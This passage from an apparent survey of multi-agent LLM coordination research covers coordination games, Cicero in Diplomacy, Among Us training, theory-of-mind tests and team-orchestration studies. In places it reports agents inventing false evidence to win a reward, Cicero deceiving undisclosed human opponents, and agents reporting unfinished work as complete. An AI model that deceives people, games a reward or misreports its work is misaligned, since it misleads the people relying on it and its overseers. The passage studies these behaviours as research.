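| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 140.1 | 160 |

GPT-4 scored highest in four of the five kitchens. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4-turbo scored highest in three, while GPT-3.5-turbo never exceeded 67 points. Matching trained agents without any training was notable, but every score in the table is for an agent paired with another of its own kind.

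The closest thing to an unfamiliar partner in Agashe's thesis was a program that imitated human players. In nine of ten combinations of kitchen and starting position, GPT-4 scored higher with this partner than a reinforcement learner trained alongside a model of human play did. Agashe never paired a GPT-4 agent with one of the reinforcement learners, or with an agent that used a different language model or scaffold.

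The scaffold also did some of the coordinating. It listed the feasible actions, worked out the routes and, when the two cooks blocked each other, either prompted GPT-4 for another action or made an agent move away. In a new kitchen where one cook had to open a gate for the other, GPT-4 scored zero at first, then 180 after Agashe added an instruction to help the partner when necessary.

### Nine small games

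*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents from different developers together, without a specialised scaffold. It uses nine games small enough that failures are easy to trace. One of them, Narrow Tunnel, is modelled on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars waiting for each other at a narrow passage.

The experiments used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what it has observed, then writes its next action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program with instructions for both roles. In self-play, one program fills both roles, and in cross-play, two different programs fill one role each. The prompts included an explanation of the scoring and an instruction to aim for a high score with independently made partners.

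The table gives average scores for programs by five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Self-play | Cross-play between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | signal which animal is present, or pay to show it | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | settle on a code over ten rounds | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | the same, but the sender cannot see its own signals | 73.4 | 51.2 |
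| Tiny Hanabi | signal a card with a move; one code is best | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | the same, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | cross a bridge that soon collapses under two | −184.6 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | swap ends through a gap with room for one | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | choose a row and a column that meet in a rewarded cell | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | pull the same one of five levers, ten times | 4.6 | 5.5 |

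The drop is steepest in Cat and Dog and in the first version of Ad-Hoc Conventions, where a program can set a code in advance. In Permuted Levers, each player sees the levers in its own scrambled order, even in self-play, so a program cannot gain by relying on the numbering and there is no drop. In Brittle Bridge, some programs showed a more basic weakness: they collapsed the bridge, which costs 1,000 points, even in self-play.

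Text agents also struggled. Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each playing with copies of itself, and judged their failure rates too high in seven of the nine games.

### Cat and Dog

In Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob either guesses the animal or declines to guess. The pair earns 10 points if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and earns 0.5 if he declines. Alice and Bob can't communicate in any other way.

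If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain. If she uses the light and Bob reads it correctly with probability *p*, they earn on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This is more than 5 only if *p* is greater than 0.75, so Alice should signal only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob uses the same code. "On" could mean cat or dog, and the rules favour neither, so with a stranger *p* is about one half and the signal is worth nothing on average. One English sentence exchanged before the game would be enough to agree on a code, so the game tests what agents do when they cannot ask.

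Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then argued that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning and called "light on = dog" the "natural convention". It guessed dog and did not consider declining.

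Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. It averaged −0.75 points over 100 games with a copy of itself. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually played correctly, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light alone as Bob.

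### Playing with a copy

A model that consistently picks the same code as the natural one should do best when told that its partner is the same model. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding to the prompt that the other player was "an identical instance of yourself" in a different role. A consistent model could then safely signal and earn 10 points.

The agents played worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It now turned on the light regardless of the animal, so even a perfect copy in Bob's place could be right only half the time. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, both guessed more often instead of declining.

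The agents thus acted as though they shared a convention with their copies when they did not. This may be because a text agent chooses its code only after seeing the animal. The same agent may find "on means cat" natural when it sees a cat and "on means dog" natural when it sees a dog. Bob sees only the light, so he cannot tell which code the agent chose.

Irrelevant changes in wording also affected the agents. When the choice was presented as one between a red and a blue light, with the same payoffs, the GPT models removed the wall more often. When Hayler and colleagues translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended it for 1 point.

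### More reasoning

Longer reasoning had mixed effects in Cat and Dog, although it improves models' results on many mathematical problems. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with low reasoning effort and 0.86 with high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to act as if it and its partner shared a convention. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower with more effort, but its differences were within the margin of error.

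Newer models did improve with more effort, though by very different amounts. These are the rates at which they removed the wall as Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is generally more capable than GPT-5.2, but it made the safe choice far less often. Some reasoning does seem necessary, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played much worse with reasoning turned off.

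Hayler and colleagues suggest that the agents fail because they do not notice that no convention exists and because their theory of mind (the ability to represent what a partner knows or believes) is weak. The experiments do not separate these two causes.

### When labels help

The names of cards and actions did help programs coordinate in some games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs written by different models independently matched card 1 with action A and card 2 with action C, which earned them 9.5 of 10 points. Other-play and similar methods cannot use the order of letters and numbers, so they choose a safe option worth 8 points.

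Text agents also did well in Hint-Guess, a game outside the main nine. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds a red circle and a blue square, and the hinter holds a red circle and a green triangle. If the target is the blue square, the hinter can show the triangle, and the guesser can reason that a hinter who meant the red circle would have shown its own red circle. The text agents gave such human-like hints in nearly every game and matched people's scores. Code agents relied on alphabetical order or position and did badly.

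In other games, the labels suggested more than one answer. Some Cat and Dog programs paired the first animal, the cat, with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with "off". Alphabetical order would not settle the choice across languages either, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Hayler and colleagues also built a lever game with two rival focal points, one lever that paid slightly more than the others and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either choice is sensible, but the two models fail to coordinate every time because they pick different levers. Without the arrow, only the higher payoff would have stood out.

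### A shared statement of principles

Other-play works because independent designers adopt the same general rule. Hayler and colleagues tried the same idea with a short text that every developer could put in the prompt. It instructs agents to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one they plan to use and whether the players could swap roles.

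This solved the problem in Cat and Dog, where Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in all sixteen pairings, with five games per pairing. Showing the agents examples of good play from three other games was much less reliable, and some pairings still averaged −1. Code agents from different models improved from −0.5 to 4.5.

The statement made agents too cautious elsewhere. In the game Ad-Hoc Conventions, a pair can try a code in the first round and keep it if it works, as groups do when they form conventions through repeated contact. GPT-5.2 text agents averaged 82.7 points without the statement. With it, they revealed the answer in every round and scored exactly 50.

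This affects how to read the paper's headline figures. The statement lowered the failure rate of text agents in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But a game of Ad-Hoc Conventions counts as a failure only if the score is 49.5 points or less, so a pair that always plays safe never fails. For both models, two of the games with lower failure rates are versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions in which the average score fell by more than a third. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to step on first.

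Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and test statements. The best was an instruction to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this statement than with the handwritten one.

Neither text helped in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. LLM agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 points that a reinforcement-learning method achieves. In a common failure, the player who received a hint assumed it should play every card the hint touched, which the player who gave the hint had not meant.

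Hayler and colleagues cite a study of full Hanabi by Mahesh Ramesh and colleagues. The strongest LLM agents in that study averaged about 15 points in cross-play, with lenient scoring and a scaffold that made some deductions for them. Experienced people score more than 20, and the best reinforcement learners for zero-shot coordination score more than 24, though those learners were trained for Hanabi and played with partners trained by the same method. Earlier agents can therefore still be better partners in a game known in advance, but an LLM agent can join a game without being prepared for it.

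## Reasoning about what others know and intend

In Hint-Guess, the guesser has to work out why the hinter showed a green triangle and not a red circle. This takes theory of mind, which researchers rank by order. The order counts how many other beliefs sit inside the agent's own. Suppose the courier's agent has just learned that the Mill Road bridge is closed:

| Order | What the courier's agent thinks | What it can do as a result |
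|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | The bridge is closed. | Choose another road |
| First | The bakery thinks the bridge is open. | Warn the bakery |
| Second | The bakery thinks that I think the bridge is open. | Confirm that it knows, so the bakery stops trying to reach the driver |

A manager in a contract net can choose between bids using only zeroth-order beliefs, because the bids contain everything it has to compare. First-order beliefs matter when agents hold different information and someone has to decide whom to tell. Interpreting a hint can require second-order beliefs. The guesser can rule out the red circle only by assuming that the hinter considered how the guesser would read each card.

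Some earlier agents had theory of mind too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions recursive, probabilistic and neural versions. One neural version, ToMnet (2018), learned to predict other agents' behaviour from records of their past behaviour. These programs worked in small, fixed worlds. For open conversation, designers have either combined a language model with a separate program that predicts others' intentions, or prompted or trained the language model to predict them itself.

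### Cicero's separate planner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all commit to their moves at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, so players need allies, but their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that played the game against people.

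A few older Diplomacy programs, starting with Diplomat in the 1980s, had negotiated with formal proposals, but the strongest programs played a version without talk. They learned by self-play, which can in principle find an unbeatable strategy for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but this isn't guaranteed when a player needs allies. Bakhtin and colleagues had already trained a program that reached superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly with several human players, because its habits did not fit what human allies expected. Conversation makes it harder to meet those expectations, because self-play tends to produce private codes.

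Cicero's language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, therefore learned to talk from 12.9 million messages that people sent in about 40,000 games. But a model that only imitates such messages may propose illegal moves or promise moves it doesn't plan to make. To prevent this, Cicero's planner first chooses an intent, a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The language model then writes a message that fits the intent. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the message asks Italy for that support. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give away too much. Cicero plans again after every message it sends or receives.

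The planner predicts the moves of player *i* by assuming that the player wants a policy *πᵢ* that makes

*uᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π₋ᵢ*) − *λ* *D*(*πᵢ* ‖ *τᵢ*)

as large as possible. Here *uᵢ* is how well the player can expect to do when the others follow their policies *π₋ᵢ*. The policy *τᵢ* is an estimate, learned from human games, of what a person would do in this position after this conversation. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *πᵢ* departs from *τᵢ*. With a large *λ*, Cicero expects players to act as people usually do after such a conversation, and with a small *λ* it expects them to follow their own interests.

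In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed on condition that France withdraw a fleet, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and withdrew the fleet. When England said it could not trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and stayed to defend itself. When England also asked France to move its armies off the coast, Cicero moved the fleet but kept the armies in place.

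Cicero also has to keep track of who knows what, because players talk in private. It predicts a player's moves using only its own conversation with that player, so it does not expect a victim to prepare for an attack that Cicero has arranged with somebody else.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents and 14.3% for an equal split among seven players. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect this helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

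The league score is for the whole system and does not separate the value of talking from that of good planning. A smaller test does show what the planner added to the messages. Experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 positions:

| What the language model received | Fits the position | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| The conversation and the position | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
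| The conversation, the position and an intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Cicero's theory of mind was narrow. It modeled how a message would affect moves in the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over the whole game. It also could not plan to ask a question or explain itself, because its intents could contain only moves.

### Training one model to speak and listen

Cicero also needed a large archive of human conversations about its one game. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model, without such an archive, to play and talk in a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms, and one secret imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject someone. The crew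 wins by ejecting the imposter or finishing its tasks.

An ordinary reinforcement learner gets its main reward only at the end of the game, which tells it little about whether a particular sentence was useful. Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. To teach crewmates to listen, they asked each one between messages whom it would vote for, and penalised it by −log *p*, where *p* was the probability it gave to the true imposter. To teach them to speak, they rewarded each message by the change

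*B*(after) − *B*(before),

where *B* is the sum of those probabilities over all living crewmates. If three crewmates give the imposter 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 before a message and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

The untrained crew won less than 20% of games. The fully trained crew won twice as often as one trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. Against imposters trained to mislead it, the crew still won 51–56% of the time.

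The trained crewmates accused suspects and described where they had seen them, as human players do. They also invented evidence, since they were rewarded for moving the others towards the right suspect even when their messages were false. In some early runs, all the crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. This was a private convention like those of self-trained Hanabi agents. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training.

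It is less clear whether the speakers modelled their listeners. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes predicting what people will do from planning how to change what they think. The reward for speaking seems to train such planning. But Sarkar and colleagues found that naming any player made the others more likely to vote against that player, so a crewmate could earn the reward by naming its suspect every time, without considering what the listeners had seen.

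### Testing whether a group is more than its members

A prompt can also ask an agent to consider the other agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested how this affects a group of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot exchange messages, see one another's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

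The obvious method is binary search, in which each agent guesses the middle of the remaining range. If all ten agents do this in the same way, their total is always a multiple of ten, so it swings above and below a target of 127 without ever reaching it. They can reach it only if some of them guess differently.

Riedl's main measure compares the group as a whole with its members taken one at a time:

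*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and *I* is mutual information, which Lowe and colleagues used to link messages with actions. The first term measures the information that the group's current error contains about its next error. The second measures the information that each agent's guess contains about that next error separately, and adds up the results. If *S* is positive, the group as a whole contains information about its next error that the members taken separately do not. Riedl calls this synergy.

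Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and only whether their guesses match repeats from round to round. One agent's guess then reveals nothing about the next round, but the two guesses together reveal one bit, so *S* = 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same guess and switch between high and low together. Each agent's guess alone reveals the whole bit, so *S* = 1 − 2 = −1. The measure therefore penalises agents that duplicate one another.

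Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first, a plain prompt, explained the game and recommended binary search. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third, the theory-of-mind prompt, kept the personas and added an instruction for each agent to think through what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing.

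*S* was above zero with all three prompts when pooled over many games. Only about 3.5% of individual games were significant at the 5% level, so the result depends on pooling. The theory-of-mind prompt, which asked agents to think about the others, did not clearly increase synergy. A related test on pairs of agents found significant synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt, although the theory-of-mind groups did better on one stricter version of this test.

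The instruction had a clearer effect on alignment. Riedl measured how much information the guesses of three agents together gave about the group's next error, after correcting for chance and for trends over time. This measure was close to zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third. Groups given the third prompt also more often had members that differed in lasting ways, for example some that regularly guessed higher than others.

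Better alignment did not produce significantly more wins with GPT-4.1. Riedl estimated that the third prompt helped indirectly by increasing synergy, but the estimate just missed significance (*p* = 0.053). He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt, and these are the shares of groups that found the target:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
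|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped every model somewhat. Adding the instruction to think about the other agents lowered the scores of three of the four models, though differences of a few points mean little with samples of this size. The third prompt also included the instruction to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", which gives agents most of the solution to the task. The improvement in alignment may therefore come from following that instruction, without any model of the other agents.

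Qwen3's written reasoning shows how thinking about other agents can go wrong. An agent would learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions to look for a number in between, when the other agents had probably changed their guesses. Some agents did realise this, but kept reconsidering their own guess because they could not tell what the others would do next. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess when this happened.

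### People and LLM agents in the same game

People learn to play this game well. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared LLM agents with human groups from an experiment published in 2011, using the same targets and group sizes (2 to 17 players). Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half of the games, the feedback gave only the direction of the error. In the other half, it also gave the size, such as "too low by 25".

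The table shows the average number of rounds needed to solve a game, with unsolved games counted as 15 rounds. The LLM agents were prompted to reason step by step.

| Feedback and group size | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only, 2–3 players | 9.3 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Direction only, 4–7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction only, 10–17 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
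| Size of error, 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Size of error, 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| Size of error, 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The best LLM groups kept up with people, and the small ones were faster than people when they knew only the direction of the error. But people gained much more than the LLM groups from also learning its size. Knowing the size made Gemini's groups slower, and its large groups never found the target.

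This is probably because the agents reacted too strongly. If three players are 30 too low in total and each adds 30, the group ends up 60 too high. Adding 30 would be right for a player if the others changed nothing. Each should add 10 only if it expects the others to do the same. Maini and colleagues measured the reaction as the slope of the group's next change against its error, where a slope of −1 corrects the error exactly. The average slope was −0.77 for people and −1.39 for LLM agents, so after an error of 30, human groups would correct by about 23 and LLM groups by about 42.

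LLM agents also kept changing their guesses, and none kept one number for a whole game. In human groups, fewer players switched as the total approached the target. In games that gave the size of the error, 4% of human players in small groups and 19% in large groups kept one number throughout. This made the task easier for the others, who had fewer changing guesses to allow for.

People improved with practice, finishing 0.91 rounds sooner with each successive game when they knew only the direction and 0.57 rounds sooner when they knew the size. The LLM agents mostly stayed at the same level, although their context contained the guesses and feedback from all the earlier games. Mixing different models in one group did not help, and neither did a prompt that advised each agent to develop a consistent role and react less when the others reacted too much. In small groups, this prompt made the agents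 slower in five of six comparisons, even though it also gave them the group's exact total. This is further reason to doubt that asking agents to consider the others is enough for them to coordinate well.

Training changed the behaviour more than prompting did. Maini and colleagues rewarded another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for keeping its previous guess when a second model judged its reasons coherent. Over training, it went from almost never keeping a guess to almost always keeping one. Versions from the middle of training often solved the most games in the fewest rounds. A group needs some members who change their guesses and some who don't, because a wrong total stays wrong if nobody changes.

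All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may react more moderately.

### Pattern matching or a model of other minds

The trained agents coordinated better after learning a habit, although training did not reward them for predicting anyone. Other successes that look like theory of mind may also be learned patterns. The dispute over whether they are began with false-belief tests, which psychologists use with children. In one test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket can represent a belief that the child knows is false.

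In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models passed tests of reasoning about what others believe. To rule out memorised answers, his 2024 paper used forty new stories written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story could make models fail. For instance, a person can see what is in a transparent bag, but models often answered that the person would believe a false label on it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many of these errors come from poor knowledge of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. Models have never seen a transparent bag, and they make far fewer of these mistakes when the story states what the character can see.

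Even if a model correctly answers a question about what another agent believes, that doesn't show it will use that belief when it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that what models say others will do often doesn't predict how the models themselves act.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests prediction and action separately. Its agents play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek against short programs with a known order of theory of mind. Both sides choose between two options, and the seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't. Because the opponent follows explicit rules, Xie and colleagues can calculate what it believes and how likely it is to choose each option. In a fixed game, a program with hand-written theory of mind can still outplay a large language model. A second-order program beat Qwen2.5-72B by an average of 13 points when the model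 was the seeker and 16 when it was the hider.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves raised its score in both roles against the second-order opponent. But when Xie and colleagues tested its forecasts of the opponent's next choice, the mean squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a forecast of 50% every time. The forecasts covered only six matches, but they suggest that the model had learned to play better without learning to predict its opponent's choices.

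The much stronger GPT-5.4 had a different weakness, which was inferring the opponent's beliefs from the history of play. Given the opponent's rules, it could nearly always calculate the opponent's next move. When Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent believed, it made the best choice 96% of the time, up from 67%. But when it had to infer those beliefs itself, its estimates were worse than a constant guess of 50%, and stating those estimates before forecasting did not reliably improve its forecasts. Pattern matching is too simple a description of GPT-5.4, because it can reason from another agent's beliefs once it has them. It has more trouble working them out from behaviour, which an agent must do in a group whose members don't announce what they think.

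An experimenter can test whether an agent models other minds or has only learned a pattern by changing what a partner knows and leaving everything else the same. In Among Us, for example, one listener might have witnessed the murder while another was in a different room. A speaker that models its listeners should give the second one more evidence, while a speaker that has only learned to name suspects would tell both the same thing. In the reverse test, the experimenter changes the names, objects and wording but not what anyone knows, and the agent's behaviour should stay the same. In repeated games where a partner's beliefs change, the agent should also predict the partner's moves better than a simple count of past moves does, and it should base its own actions on those predictions.

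## Dividing the work

Before an agent can hand over part of a job, it has to find the parts and decide what the next agent needs to know. Suppose someone asks an LLM agent to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The agent might take four steps:

1. It reads the goal and lists the subtasks: find the companies, look up each board and combine the names.
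2. It looks for dependencies. The lookups need the list of companies, but they don't need one another, so several agents can do them at once.
3. It writes instructions for the other agents, perhaps giving each one ten companies and asking for the names in the same format.
4. When the answers come back, it merges them, removes duplicates and sends an agent to find any board that is missing.

All four steps consist of reading and writing text. A model's training text contains many plans, recipes and job descriptions, which is probably why the model can produce a sensible list for a task it has not seen.

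A programmer could write the same steps as fixed code. The code would run the same way every time and be easy to test, but it would be useless for a question about the effects of a merger. In a contract net, a contractor could also split its task, but only with a procedure that someone had written for that type of task. Earlier planning programs could work out a sequence of steps themselves if someone had formally described every possible action and its effects. An LLM agent needs neither the procedure nor the descriptions, but its list of steps may change from one run to the next or leave out a step.

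### A lead agent and its helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which uses the board-member question as an example, describes an orchestrated team, in which one agent assigns the work. This lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether to order more searches, and at the end a separate agent adds the citations.

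The early versions divided work badly because the lead agent would write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In that case, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's developers therefore prompted the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

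The lead agent also misjudged how many subagents it needed, sometimes starting 50 for a simple question. The developers added rules to its prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. So the model chooses the subtasks, but people supplied much of the advice on how to delegate.

On Anthropic's own research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. But the team also used far more computation. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain doesn't measure how much dividing the work well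 helped. It may have helped somewhat, because subagents with separate contexts can together read more than fits into one.

Anthropic considers teams of a lead agent and subagents a poor fit for work with many dependencies, including most programming. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent waits for a whole set of subagents to finish, so it can't redirect one that has gone off course, and the subagents can't warn each other.

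### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents under more equal conditions, giving both the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising the agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Separate agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a flat team, which has no manager, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. In an orchestrated team, a manager split the task and merged the results. A hybrid team had a manager and also let the other agents talk to each other. The table gives a single agent's average success on five of the six benchmarks, and how much higher or lower three of these arrangements scored.

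| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Flat team | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

In finance, the orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its agents could work in parallel, with one studying news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effect on its operations. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

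The Minecraft tasks had no work that was useful to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Sharing the steps also leaves each agent with fewer. If four agents share 40 steps equally, each has 10, so none can complete a 12-step chain alone.

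Orchestrated teams did better in finance and software, and flat teams did better in the other three rows, but these differences were much smaller than the differences between tasks. A manager could in principle catch errors before they spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors 17.2 times among separate agents, 7.8 times in flat teams and 4.4 times in orchestrated ones. However, these factors measure extra work in the agents' records, and they did not significantly predict performance. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

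Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but report overheads of 263% for flat teams and 285% for orchestrated teams. The match therefore seems to apply to the maximum number of steps, not to the tokens agents used. Some of the gain in finance may come from extra computation. The losses in Minecraft look worse, because the teams lost despite using more computation.

They also conclude that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of this threshold from that of the tasks' structure. Single agents scored below the threshold in finance, which was easy to divide, and above it in Minecraft, which was hard to divide. They also scored above it in office work, yet flat teams did slightly better than single agents there. In the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, single agents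 succeeded at only 34.4%, but separate agents gained 1.7% and orchestrated teams lost 19.2%.

Their statistical model predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it explained only 37% of the variation in scores, compared with 36% for a simpler version based on the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) applies the Minecraft losses to scientific research, which it describes as mostly sequential. It uses results from an earlier version of the study, which had 180 configurations. The Minecraft benchmark tests crafting recipes, so it is weak evidence about scientific research.

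### Where hand-overs break

Even when the work divides cleanly, it can go wrong as it passes from one agent to another. Cemri and colleagues noticed agents reporting unfinished work as complete and built a taxonomy of such failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the taxonomy sorts 1,642 records of agents working in seven frameworks into 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of an earlier set of just over 200 records, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines the individual types.

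| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | An agent ignores its instructions or steps outside its role |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent guesses when it should ask, withholds information or ignores what another agent found |
| Verification | 21% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

The subagents that duplicated each other's research on chips had vague instructions, and none of them asked what the lead agent meant. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents estimated the probability of an event, and the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Qi, Ma and colleagues point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) that an invented fact can pass through so many agents that its origin is hard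 to find.

Agents that work for different people and keep their own information have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds types of failure that Cemri's taxonomy lacks, such as when the rest of the team never discovers an agent's useful ability. Other failures occur in both settings, such as delegating a job and then not using the result.

Some hand-overs fail because the scaffold's code cannot read the model's output. In AgentVerse, a framework that lets a model recruit its own team, the model has to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, and found that format errors caused 57% of the failures on competition mathematics. KQML agents had a similar problem with unknown terms.

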